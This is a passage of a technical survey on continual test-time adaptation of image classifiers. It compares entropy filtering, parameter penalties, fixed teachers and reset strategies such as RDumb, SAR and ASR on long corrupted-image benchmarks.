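| Entropy minimisation | 24.6 | 47.6 |
| With the entropy filter | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| With the flat-region step as well | 37.0 | 54.5 |
| With an automatic reset as well | 37.0 | 58.2 |

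On the ResNet, the filter alone was barely more accurate than the frozen model. Adding the flat-region step could help much more. On fog, for example, it raised accuracy from 2.4% to 49.3%, compared with 2.6% for plain entropy minimisation. But even with both parts, the ResNet was less accurate than the frozen model on five of the 15 corruptions, including snow (23.5% against 40.4%).

### Limiting each image's gradient

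Niu and colleagues also tried clipping, which shrinks any gradient larger than a set limit. They clipped the gradient of the whole batch and found that a low limit prevented useful learning, while the model still collapsed with a higher one.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy*, clipped each image's gradient before averaging:

ḡ = g / max(1, ‖g‖/c)

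They wanted to limit how much the adapted model could reveal about any one input, and found that clipping also improved accuracy. They compared clipping with parts of EATA and SAR, all added to Tent, on a vision transformer going through the 15 corruptions without a reset. Each row uses the best learning rate they found for it.

| Addition to Tent | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.8 |
| Entropy filter | 63.1 |
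| Redundancy filter | 65.8 |
| Both filters | 63.7 |
| Flat-region step | 60.7 |
| Clipping each image's gradient | 64.9 |

The frozen model had 55.0%. The redundancy filter, which had mostly saved computation in the ETA experiments, did best here. The flat-region step added nothing, although Li and colleagues write that it matters more than SAR's filters. The two studies are hard to compare because SAR's tests presented images in class order and included runs that were close to collapse. With a well-tuned learning rate, the flat-region step may have little to fix. The step is also slow. SAR took 340 milliseconds per batch, compared with 174 for Tent and 189 for Tent with clipping.

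The best clipping limit was so low that it affected every image, making all their updates the same size. But clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so a wrong prediction still moves the model the wrong way. Adding clipping to the complete EATA method improved it by only 0.1 points.

### Ranked Entropy Minimization

ETA and SAR still train the model to be as confident as possible on the samples that pass the filter. Ranked Entropy Minimization (REM), from the paper by Han and colleagues whose collapsing runs appeared earlier, changes that objective. It assumes that a model should be less confident about an image when part of the object is hidden.

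1. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention scores indicate which patches matter most to the prediction. REM makes one copy with the top 10% of patches hidden and another with the top 20% hidden.
2. The model predicts a class for the original and both copies.
3. A consistency loss pulls each prediction towards those from less-hidden versions. It is the cross-entropy between the two, and the less-hidden prediction serves as a fixed target.
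4. A ranking loss checks each pair for the expected order of entropies. With H₁ for the less-hidden version, H₂ for the more-hidden one and a margin m, it is max(0, H₁ − H₂ + m).
5. The algorithm adds the two losses, with a weight λ on the second, and updates the normalisation scales and shifts.

Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the original image has an entropy of 0.50. If the masked copy has an entropy of 0.65, the gap exceeds the margin, so the ranking loss is zero and doesn't push the original's entropy lower. If the masked copy has an entropy of 0.55, the loss is 0.05 and the update lowers the original's entropy. Tent would lower it in both cases.

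REM also stops a constant answer from getting the lowest possible loss. If the model assigns probability 1 to "geyser" for all three versions, every entropy is zero and each of the three pairs adds m to the loss. But the gradient is still zero, because the loss treats the masked entropy as a constant and the other entropy can't go below zero, so REM can't move a fully collapsed model out of collapse.

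REM averaged 39.2% error over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, compared with 55.8% for the frozen model and 45.2% for SAR. Training on the true labels gave 35.7%, only 3.5 points lower than REM. In fog, where simple pseudo-labelling had collapsed, REM's error was 35.4%. REM took about twice as long as Tent, and it raised error on one mild condition, CIFAR-100-C's brightness change, from 11.8% to 15.5%.

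Han and colleagues also stopped adaptation after ten corruptions and tested the model on the other five. A higher learning rate lowered error on the first ten from 45.4% to 42.1% but raised it on the unseen five from 41.4% to 44.9%. Faster adaptation to current corruptions can thus make the model less accurate on later ones.

The model collapsed early on the CIFAR sets without the two losses. It did not collapse on any of the three datasets when both losses were used and the object was hidden, rather than the background or random patches. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some images break their assumption and that they have no rigorous proof. Their main evidence comes from a single pass through the corruptions, and ETA also looked stable on that test.

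### Reliability without entropy

DeYO adds a second test to the entropy filter. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls. If "car" drops from 80% to 30%, the model was probably using the object's shape. If "car" stays at 75%, the model may have been using the background or texture, so DeYO skips the image. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* still uses this pair of tests in 2026.

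Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, add an alteration that should not change the answer. Their method, DualTTA, slightly changes the mean and spread of the network's early features, which resembles a change in colour or contrast. It then sorts the images into three groups:

- If shuffling lowers the predicted class's probability by more than 0.4 and the change of style lowers it by less than 0.7, the prediction is probably right, and DualTTA lowers its entropy.
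- If shuffling lowers it by less than 0.4 and the change of style by more than 0.7, the prediction is probably wrong, and DualTTA raises its entropy.
- It leaves out all other images.

On 50,000 images with impulse noise, 71% of the "probably right" predictions were right and 82% of the "probably wrong" ones were wrong. The "probably right" group can still include a truck mistaken for a car because of its outline.

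Nguyen and colleagues also counted the images that the older filters let through on ImageNet-C. EATA used 11.7% of all images (7.0% with correct predictions and 4.7% with wrong ones), so about 40% of its training signals were wrong. About a third of DeYO's were wrong. DualTTA used 25.8% of the images and treated about a quarter of those wrongly. The share of images that a filter lets through depends heavily on the set-up, since ETA used about half of them in its original ResNet-50 tests.

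Better selection did not always give better accuracy. On the vision transformer, DualTTA averaged 63.0%, compared with 62.4% for EATA. On the group-normalised ResNet, DualTTA averaged 41.8%, compared with 45.4% for EATA. In fog, DualTTA reached only 20.7% on the ResNet, while the frozen model reached 34.0%.

*MIRA* (2026) instead makes small random changes to the classifier and gives less weight to images whose confident predictions change. The paper notes that such a prediction may still be correct. Predictions that stay the same can also be wrong.

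### What filtering cannot do alone

The clearest test of the filters is the comparison between ETA and EATA on CCC-Medium. Both methods use the same filters, but EATA also penalizes parameter change. ETA collapsed but EATA did not, so the filters alone were not enough and the penalty prevented collapse.

One likely reason is that the filter depends on the model it is supposed to protect. Entropy minimisation makes predictions more confident, so more images pass the threshold over time, including ones the model gets wrong. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) measured this kind of decay in a filter that separates known from unknown classes. When the adapting model ran the filter, the filter was accurate for about 300 batches and then got much worse. Using the source model instead avoided that feedback, but it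 misjudged many known objects because it had not adapted to the new conditions. The paper therefore combines two filters, one of which uses a moving average of the adapting model.

In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) also revise the loss of their earlier method, EATA, acknowledging that entropy minimisation makes it overconfident. The new version, EATA-C, compares the full network with a smaller one made by randomly skipping layers. It trains the smaller network to agree with a blend of both predictions, lowers entropy where the two choose the same class and raises it where they differ. On a ResNet-50, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 14.3 to 5.7 points, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 49.5%. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone gave a gap of 2.7 points, but only 33.7% accuracy. EATA-C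 also keeps the old entropy threshold, so a confident mistake that both networks share still passes the filter.

A stricter threshold also has a drawback, because it removes the unfamiliar images that most need adaptation. In the ETA tests, 76% of images with moderate noise passed the entropy filter, but only 53% of those with heavy noise did. Li and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.05 ln 1000 and got exactly the frozen model's accuracy on each of the first five corruptions, presumably because almost no images passed. On one of these, glass blur, the frozen model had its lowest accuracy, 32.3%, while clipping, which kept every image, reached 56.9%.

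Uncertain images can also contain useful information, as suggested by the earlier experiment without any images that the model initially classified correctly. *SPARNet* (2025) therefore trains on them with a self-supervised task that doesn't use the model's uncertain predictions as labels. *POEM* (2025) looks for reliable images among those that entropy filters reject, and finds that pseudo-label accuracy can vary among images in the same entropy range.

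## Holding parameters near the original model

The penalty that kept EATA stable on CCC-Medium with a ResNet-50 grows as parameters move away from their source values. Several other methods also use the source model to limit drift while adaptation continues. They all need a stored copy of the source model's weights, and some also need data from the original conditions.

### EATA's penalty on important parameters

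EATA minimises

L = S(x) E(x) + λ Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

The first term is the filtered entropy loss from the previous section. In the second, θᵢ⁰ is the source value of parameter i, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and ωᵢ makes it more costly to move parameters that strongly affect the source model's predictions. To find ωᵢ, Niu and colleagues run the source model on Q unlabelled images from the original conditions, take its most probable classes ŷ as pseudo-labels and average the squared gradients:

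ωᵢ = (1/Q) Σ (∂ log p(ŷ | x; θ⁰) / ∂θᵢ)²

This is an estimate of the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a model's probabilities are to each parameter.

If the entropy loss has a constant gradient g with respect to a parameter, the parameter stops moving where the penalty's gradient cancels g, at a distance of |g|/(2λωᵢ) from its source value. For the same g, a parameter with a hundredth of the ωᵢ can therefore move a hundred times as far.

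Niu and colleagues used 2,000 images to estimate ω, but 300 were enough for stable results. Engineers could record these images for the car in clear weather before release. In a run through 15 corruptions without a reset, Tent's accuracy on both corrupted and clean images fell towards zero after the first three corruptions, while EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of the unadapted model.

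Press and colleagues noticed that EATA's official code takes the images for its penalty from ImageNet's clean validation set. They thought EATA should have no access to the training distribution, so they used the first 2,000 images of the stream instead. EATA still stayed more accurate than the frozen ResNet-50 on CCC, so the penalty can work without clean images.

With the penalty, the vision transformer did worse on CCC-Medium than the frozen model, which had 42.0% accuracy. Raising λ from 2,000 to 3,000 and then 4,000 lowered accuracy from 38.5% to 27.8% and then 16.5%. Overshooting may be the reason. In plain gradient descent, the penalty multiplies a parameter's distance from its source value by 1 − 2ηλωᵢ at each step. Once 2ηλωᵢ exceeds 2, each correction moves the parameter past its source value and leaves it further away than before.

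A model can also fail while its weights are still close to their source values. When Press and colleagues ran ETA on CCC-Medium, its weights grew visibly only after accuracy had collapsed. In the recurring test by Hoang and colleagues, where ImageNet-C images arrive grouped by class, EATA had 99.0% error on its twentieth pass through the data despite its penalty on weight changes.

### Pulling weights back at every step

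After each update, CoTTA draws a random number for every one of the student's weights and applies

θᵢ ← θᵢ⁰ with probability p, and otherwise leaves θᵢ as it is.

Randomly restoring weights to their original values needs no extra data. Wang and colleagues give the probability p of restoring each weight at each step as 0.01, while Press and colleagues and Sójka and colleagues use 0.001. The share of weights never restored after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.001, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000.

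ROID, the method in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023), instead keeps averaging the adapted weights with the source weights. A simple rule of this kind is

θ ← (1 − r) θ + r θ⁰

where r is the share of the source model mixed in each time. The averaging needs no extra data either.

Suppose every update moves a weight by the same amount d. If the weight is a distance x from its source value, one update and one averaging step change that distance to (1 − r)(x + d). The distance settles at d(1 − r)/r, which is 999d for r = 0.001 and 99d for r = 0.01. Random restoration with p = r gives the same distance on average, but some weights have just returned to their source values while others have drifted for thousands of steps.

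Restoration did well in early tests, lowering CoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C from 17.4% to 16.2%. Wang and colleagues also tested their street-scene network on ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow. CoTTA's score in fog was 70.9 in the first round and 70.8 in the last, while Tent's fell from 69.0 to 61.8.

Longer tests are less favourable. Sójka and colleagues varied the restoration rate on four datasets, each repeated 20 times, and measured these accuracies in per cent:

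| Weights restored per step | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 54.5 |
| 0.1% | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| 1% | 53.7 | 24.8 | 35.6 | 13.7 |
| 10% | 73.1 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 26.9 |
| Frozen model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 |

Restoring 0.1% of the parameters made little difference on ImageNet-C and made results nine points worse on DomainNet-126. None of the six restoration rates tested (the table leaves out two lower ones) beat the frozen model on all four datasets.

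One weakness of CoTTA is that it restores the student's weights but takes its pseudo-labels from the teacher. Restoring a student weight moves the teacher's copy only a thousandth of the way towards the source value at the next update, so the drifted teacher keeps training the student. *CTTA-T* (2025), a method for text, restores randomly chosen teacher weights instead.

ROID's error barely changed over twenty visits in Hoang and colleagues' recurring test. On ImageNet-C, it was 62.7% on the first visit and 62.5% on the twentieth, against 82.0% for the frozen model. On CIFAR-10-C, it was 72.7% on both visits, much worse than the frozen model's 43.5%, probably because the images arrived grouped by class. ROID also weights samples and corrects its predictions, so its stability may not come from the averaging alone.

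### PeTTA: a penalty that grows with divergence

A constant penalty holds the model back even when adaptation is going well. Hoang and colleagues' method, PeTTA, strengthens the penalty as the model's features move away from those of the source model. For each class y, it keeps a running mean m of the feature vectors of images that the model assigns to y. It compares this with the source mean μ and variance σ² of each feature k:

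γ_y = 1 − exp(−Σₖ (m_yₖ − μ_yₖ)² / σ²_yₖ)

This measure is 0 when the means agree and approaches 1 as they separate. PeTTA averages it over the classes predicted in the current batch to get γ̄, and then sets

λ = γ̄ λ₀ and 1 − β = (1 − γ̄)(1 − β₀)

Here λ is again the weight of a penalty on distance from the source parameters. The smoothing factor β, written as α in the CoTTA formula, is the share of its old weights that the teacher keeps at each update. As the features diverge, the penalty grows and the teacher changes more slowly.

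If only one feature's mean has moved, by one standard deviation, γ is 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63. The penalty is at 63% of its maximum and the teacher moves at 37% of its normal speed. γ is also 0.63 if the means of a hundred features have each moved by a tenth of a standard deviation.

PeTTA also trains the student to match the frozen model's probabilities p⁰, by adding the anchor loss

L = −Σ p⁰ᵢ log pᵢ

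PeTTA needs more data than the other methods. It computes feature means and variances from the source data, and Hoang and colleagues assume that an operator without the training set can still obtain a small unlabelled sample from the same distribution. PeTTA also keeps a class-balanced memory of recent images.

In the recurring ImageNet-C test, PeTTA's error fell from 65.3% on the first visit to 60.2% on the twentieth. Hoang and colleagues then removed parts of the method and averaged the error over all 20 visits:

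| Version of PeTTA | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or anchor loss | 42.6 | 93.4 |
| Constant penalty | 42.0 | 92.9 |
| Growing penalty | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Growing penalty and slowing teacher | 23.9 | 75.7 |
| Anchor loss only | 25.4 | 68.1 |
| Full method | 22.8 | 60.5 |

The growing penalty made a large difference on CIFAR-10-C but almost none on ImageNet-C, where the anchor loss helped most. The anchor loss uses the frozen model's predictions as targets instead of comparing weights.

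The results for PeTTA on CCC conflict. Hoang and colleagues report an average error of 64% over 5.1 million images, compared with 83% for the frozen model. Sójka and colleagues found an error of 86.6% over 7.5 million images with batches of 64, worse than the frozen model's 83.2%. They had moved the original PeTTA code into their own test system, so either the settings or the longer stream could explain the difference. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation cannot be guaranteed to stop errors from accumulating.

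### How the source model fades from a moving-average teacher

CoTTA's teacher starts as a copy of the source model. Writing θ′ₙ for the teacher after n updates and θₙ for the student, the rule is

θ′ₙ = β θ′ₙ₋₁ + (1 − β) θₙ

After the first update, the teacher is βθ⁰ + (1 − β)θ₁. Putting that into the rule for the second update gives

θ′₂ = β²θ⁰ + (1 − β)(βθ₁ + θ₂)

Each further update multiplies everything already in the average by β, so after n updates

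θ′ₙ = βⁿ θ⁰ + (1 − β) Σᵢ βⁿ⁻ⁱ θᵢ, with i running from 1 to n

The coefficients add up to 1, so βⁿ is the source model's share of the teacher after n steps. With β = 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. With β = 0.9999, the teacher changes more slowly, and the share is 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000.

These percentages match those for restoring 0.1% of weights per step, because 1 − p is also 0.999. With restoration, however, 37% is the share of weights that have never been reset. A fall in that share means that more weights have returned to their source values at least once, whereas a fall in the teacher's percentage means that the source model makes up less of the average.

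When βⁿ is tiny, the average no longer contains anything that would pull the teacher back toward the source model. The teacher can still be close to it if the students in the average, which all began as copies of the source model, stayed close.

Sójka and colleagues use this formula to explain the feedback loop. They split each student update into the step that true labels would have produced and an error caused by wrong pseudo-labels. The average passes this error to the teacher unless β = 1.

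### A teacher that never changes

With β = 1, the rule becomes θ′ₙ = θ⁰, so the frozen source model supplies the targets for the whole stream. The student learns from these targets, and the system uses the student's predictions. This setup requires neither source data nor a choice of β.

Sójka and colleagues first tested the idea on a ResNet-50 with no filters, restoration or resets. They used two losses. The consistency loss is the one CoTTA uses to match the student to the teacher. The contrastive loss brings together the features of two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. The student's accuracy in per cent was as follows:

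| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C 20 times | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency, moving-average teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, fixed teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, moving-average teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, fixed teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

After one pass, the choice of teacher hardly mattered. With the moving-average teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second pass under the consistency loss and after the third under the contrastive loss.

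The large gap shows that the moving average did harm, but it doesn't show that training with the fixed teacher helped the student much. Both networks re-estimated their normalisation statistics from each batch. In the main experiments, re-estimation without any gradient updates scored 31.4% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream and 27.3% on CCC with batches of 64. The consistency loss with a fixed teacher scored no better. The contrastive loss scored about five points higher, so the student did learn something useful from that loss.

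The main experiments put a fixed teacher into four published methods: AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL. Each ran on five long streams with batches of 10 and 64. The original methods ended at least one point below the frozen model in 21 of the 40 cases. With a fixed teacher, this happened in three cases, all with batches of 10.

Sójka and colleagues also counted negative flips, which are images that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. The rate of negative flips stayed steady with a fixed teacher but rose in most runs with a moving-average teacher. A rising rate is more direct evidence of accumulating errors than a fall in overall accuracy, because new correct answers don't offset the lost ones.

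The result also held for a network that labels every pixel of a simulated street scene, tested on a stream that went from day to night 20 times. At its default learning rate, CoTTA scored 50.9, below the frozen network's 58.4, and a fixed teacher raised CoTTA's score to 60.8. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, CoTTA scored 61.5 without the fixed teacher and 61.7 with it, so careful tuning could have achieved nearly the same result as fixing the teacher.

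### Slower teachers and longer streams

Slowing the teacher without stopping it looks like a reasonable compromise, and over 20 repetitions it often was. CoTTA with β = 0.9999 reached 78.3% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 68.4% for the fixed teacher, and 50.9% on ImageNet-C, compared with 35.4%. When Sójka and colleagues extended the test to 100 repetitions, the slow teacher fell below the fixed one. (Their main text places this longer test on ImageNet-C, but the appendix and the figure caption say CIFAR-10-C.)

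The formula for the source share may explain why 20 repetitions were too few. One pass through CIFAR-10-C covers 150,000 images, or about 2,350 updates with batches of 64. At β = 0.9999, the source share is 79% after one pass, 0.9% after 20 and practically zero after 100. A smoothing factor that works in a test can therefore fail in a longer deployment.

### What a fixed teacher gives up

A fixed teacher cannot pass on anything the student has learned. The cost on a single pass depends on the method. With batches of 64, accuracy changed as follows:

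| Method | CIFAR-10-C, moving average | CIFAR-10-C, fixed | ImageNet-C, moving average | ImageNet-C, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 82.2 | 68.6 | 36.8 | 31.7 |
| RoTTA | 80.9 | 76.7 | 32.4 | 30.6 |
| AdaContrast | 82.6 | 82.4 | 34.8 | 35.1 |
| PETAL | 76.6 | 78.5 | 32.9 | 34.2 |

CoTTA loses the most accuracy when the teacher is fixed, probably because it depends mainly on matching the teacher, while AdaContrast also learns from comparing images with one another. The loss can last well beyond one pass. Over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, the original CoTTA averaged 52.8% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for the version with a fixed teacher. However, the original's negative flips rose throughout, and Sójka and colleagues expect it to collapse eventually.

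In another experiment, CoTTA's teacher was updated for one pass and then frozen. Averaged over four repeated datasets, this raised accuracy by 2.4 points compared with a teacher frozen from the start, but on DomainNet-126 it lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 49.1%. Freezing the teacher later also preserves any errors it has picked up by then.

A fixed teacher doesn't save memory either, since the system still has to hold two networks. Maharana and colleagues list teacher–student designs as memory-intensive.

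### Stable targets can still be wrong

Suppose the source model assigns an image of a truck in fog a 60% probability of "car" and 40% of "truck". A fixed teacher will make the same prediction however many times the student is updated, provided the teacher's normalisation doesn't depend on the batch. This prevents the error from growing through the teacher, but the consistency loss is still lowest when the student makes the same wrong prediction. The student can do better only if what it learns from other images and altered copies carries over to this one.

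In practice, the targets aren't completely fixed when the teacher uses batch normalisation. When Sójka and colleagues gave the teacher its stored source statistics, average accuracy fell by 5.4 points for AdaContrast, 10.6 for RoTTA and 11.1 for CoTTA. The teacher performs better when it takes its statistics from the stream, but a run of similar images can then distort its pseudo-labels. Grouping images by class reduced accuracy with fixed teachers too, though less than with moving-average teachers.

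Fixing the teacher also does not limit how far the student's parameters can move. With ten times the default learning rate, RoTTA with a fixed teacher scored 4.1% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model.

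## Resetting the model: when and how much

Penalties and fixed teachers limit drift while adaptation continues, but neither reliably recovers a model that already predicts the same class for every input, because the entropy gradient is then close to zero. A reset doesn't need the gradient, since it replaces the adapted values with the source values. The designer has to decide when to reset and how much of the model to restore.

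### A reset every 1,000 updates

RDumb, which Press and colleagues introduced alongside CCC, runs ETA and resets all the adapted parameters to their source values every 1,000 updates. With batches of 64 images, it resets every 64,000 images, or about every 71 minutes of video from a car camera recording 15 frames a second.

The reset interval was chosen using four corruptions set aside for tuning. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.0% at 500, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000. Resetting too often therefore reduced accuracy more than waiting too long, at least up to 2,000 updates. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had risen, so a model reset every 1,000 updates is near its peak accuracy most of the time.

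This simple rule beat every published method in the 2023 comparison. With a ResNet-50, RDumb's accuracy was 49.3% on CCC-Easy, 38.9% on CCC-Medium and 9.6% on CCC-Hard, about 1 to 3.5 points above EATA's. On the vision transformer, where EATA had fallen below the frozen model on CCC-Medium, RDumb reached 50.2% against the frozen model's 42.0%. But a model that resets can still do worse than the frozen model. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb scored 8.0% and the frozen model 9.3%.

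These resets also do not fully return a batch-normalised network to the frozen model. RDumb restores the scales and shifts but still takes the normalisation statistics from each batch. On a stream with long runs of one class, re-estimating the statistics can by itself make the network worse than the frozen model, even immediately after a reset. A system that needs to recover its validated model must also restore the stored statistics.

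### What each reset costs

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares accuracy over the ten batches before and the ten after each of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 points. The other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.6 points, and the model then took an average of 214 batches to return to its earlier level, or about 15 minutes at the car camera's frame rate.

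Resets at a fixed interval happen whether or not the model is collapsing. In another test, Lim and colleagues repeated four severe corruptions 20 times. Each round took about 313 updates, so the resets fell in rounds 4, 7, 10 and so on. RDumb's accuracy dropped from 36.8% in round 3 to 30.7% in round 4, then recovered to 35.7% in round 5. ETA didn't collapse on this stream even without resets, and it averaged 35.9%, compared with 34.7% for RDumb.

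### SAR: reset when entropy is abnormally low

Collapsed models have very low entropy, so SAR uses low entropy as its alarm. Niu and colleagues keep a moving average of the entropy loss on the images that pass SAR's filter:

e ← 0.9 e + 0.1 E

SAR keeps a moving average of the model's prediction entropy and restores all the adapted parameters when that average falls below 0.2, about the entropy of a 95–5 split between two classes. If the average is 1.0 and the entropy suddenly drops to zero, the reset comes after 16 updates.

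On class-ordered images, this reset rescued the vision transformer from two collapses, raising its accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost. The reset did much less for the group-normalised ResNet. When Niu and colleagues ran that network on single-image batches, it never became confident enough to trigger a reset, even though its accuracy was 12.3% on elastic distortion, a third below the frozen model's 18.6%, and 24.7% on fog, compared with the frozen model's 33.6%.

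The right threshold also depends on the task. A car-truck classifier in clear weather may well have 95% confidence on most images and classify nearly all of them correctly, but SAR would keep resetting it.

### RDumb++: reset when the predictions change

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, replaced the fixed limit with a comparison against the model's recent behaviour. The algorithm tracks a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the prediction entropy H and triggers a reset when

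|H − μ|/σ > k

with k = 2.5 in the best setting. A second version applies the same rule to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current class probabilities have moved from a reference distribution based on earlier predictions.

Both rules detect unusual change, whether or not it is harmful. A switch from fog to snow can trigger them while the model is adapting well, and so can random variation. If the entropies were independent and normally distributed, about 1.2% would lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, causing a false alarm roughly every 80 steps.

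Mishra tested full and soft resets. A soft reset blends each parameter with its source value only when the trigger fires, whereas ROID does this continually.

The table below gives accuracy in per cent on CCC-Medium, from streams of one million images. The columns are CCC's three speeds, 1,000 being the fastest.

| Method | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 15.8 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
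| RDumb | 37.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| Entropy trigger, full reset | 43.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| Entropy trigger, soft reset | 40.2 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| Divergence trigger, full reset | 42.7 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 43.8 |
| Divergence trigger, soft reset | 43.4 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 41.7 |

With full resets, the triggers gained most when conditions changed quickly. The soft versions only matched RDumb on average. Mishra describes the overall gain as 2–3 points in one place and 3–5 in another, but the gains in the table are 2.6 and 2.1 points for the two full-reset versions. Mishra also doesn't report how often the triggers fired, so the gain could come from better timing or just from a different number of resets.

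### ASR, step by step

Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), from Lim and colleagues, looks at how concentrated a whole batch's predictions are. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Average the logits over the batch, apply the softmax to get probabilities p, and compute the concentration C = Σ p log p. This is the entropy formula without its minus sign.
2. Compare C with its running average C̄ from earlier batches. If C is no higher, set C̄ ← μ C̄ + (1 − μ) C and carry on.
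3. If C is higher, restore the share r of the layers closest to the output, where r = 0.5 + 20 (C − C̄), up to a maximum of 1.
4. After a reset, put C̄ back to its starting value.

The constants are for a ResNet-50. With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 when the averaged prediction is uniform, −2.3 when it is spread equally over ten classes, and 0 when all the probability is on one class.

ASR can distinguish a confident model from a collapsed one because it averages the logits across images before computing C. Suppose a classifier for cars and trucks assigns 95% probability to "car" for one image and 95% to "truck" for another. The logits cancel, so the averaged prediction is 50-50 and C is −0.69, the lowest possible value for two classes. If the classifier assigns 95% to "car" for both images, C is −0.20. The average entropy per image is 0.20 in both cases, so SAR's rule would not distinguish them.

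When Lim and colleagues averaged the images' probabilities instead of their logits, accuracy on CCC-Hard fell to 0.69%. Their explanation is that confident predictions drive the updates and have more influence on an average of logits than on an average of probabilities.

C̄ starts at −log(0.5 × 1,000), or about −6.2, which is deliberately above the normal scores so that ASR doesn't reset immediately. C̄ then falls towards the recent scores. Suppose a healthy model's score fluctuates by about 0.05 around −6.7. With μ = 0.995, the gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.05 after about 460 batches, and an ordinary fluctuation can then trigger a reset. ASR therefore works partly as a timer and will eventually reset even a healthy model.

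The timer's speed depends on φ, the share of images on which the adapted and source models choose different classes, through μ = 1 − 0.15 (1 − φ). μ is about 0.995 at φ = 97% and 0.94 at φ = 60%, where the same gap closes in 37 batches.

### Restoring the output side first

ASR always restores at least half of the layers, which in a 15-layer network means the eight nearest the output. If C exceeds C̄ by 0.01, r is 70%, and at 0.025 it reaches 100%. Lim and colleagues start from the output because earlier studies of training on wrong labels found that the damage begins there. SAR relies on a similar idea and never adapts the last group of layers in a ResNet or the last three blocks of a vision transformer.

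Partial restoration made the resets much less harmful. About 38% of ASR's resets still lowered accuracy, but the average drop was 2.5 points, and recovery took 32 batches instead of 214.

ASR is also designed to recover what a reset erases. It adds a penalty like EATA's, but one that pulls important parameters towards an average of earlier adapted values instead of the source values. Between resets, ASR averages the parameters with equal weight on every batch, because the latest values are the best adapted but also the most likely to be corrupted. At each reset, it merges this average into a longer-term one. The penalty's strength is 5φ², so the pull is strongest when the model's answers differ most from the source model's.

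A memory of adapted values can also preserve errors. Lim and colleagues showed this by delaying ASR's resets until C exceeded C̄ by a margin. On the stream of four repeated corruptions, ETA with ASR averaged 36.9% accuracy with no margin. A margin of 0.001 lowered this to 36.3%, and a margin of 0.01 lowered it to 28.3%, well below ETA without resets.

### The 2026 results on CCC

Lim and colleagues added different safeguards to ROID, which already averages its weights with the source model's. They used a ResNet-50 and all 27 CCC runs. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

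| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
| ROID with a reset every 1,000 updates | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 50.86 | 40.89 | 13.71 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |

ASR improves on periodic resets by 1.7 points on CCC-Easy, 2.8 on CCC-Medium and 6.8 on CCC-Hard. Lim and colleagues express the CCC-Hard gain as a 44% improvement. ASR is slower, taking 0.200 seconds per batch compared with 0.125 for ROID with or without periodic resets.

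ASR was tuned on 5% of one CCC-Hard run, which is also one of the nine runs in the average. But ASR beat periodic resets by at least six points on each of the nine, so the tuning can't account for the whole gain.

Most of the improvement came from the reset rule. On a single CCC-Hard run, the full method reached 21.4%, and changing one part at a time gave these results:

| Version of ASR | Accuracy (%) |
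|---|---|
| Fixed interval of 20,000 batches | 17.2 |
| Fixed interval of 1,000 batches | 1.1 |
| All layers restored at each reset | 16.0 |
| Half of the layers restored at each reset | 20.8 |
| No pull towards earlier adapted values | 20.2 |
| Full method | 21.4 |

Always restoring half of the layers did almost as well as adjusting the share each time, so an engineer could leave out the adjustment. Resetting every 1,000 batches failed, although the same interval works well in RDumb, so a reset interval has to be tuned again whenever the rest of the method changes.

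Lim and colleagues describe ASR as insensitive to its settings, and small changes to the constants made little difference. But replacing the formula for μ with μ = φ gave 0.3% on CCC-Hard, even though it matched the full method's 42.4% on CCC-Medium.

### A random schedule of corruptions

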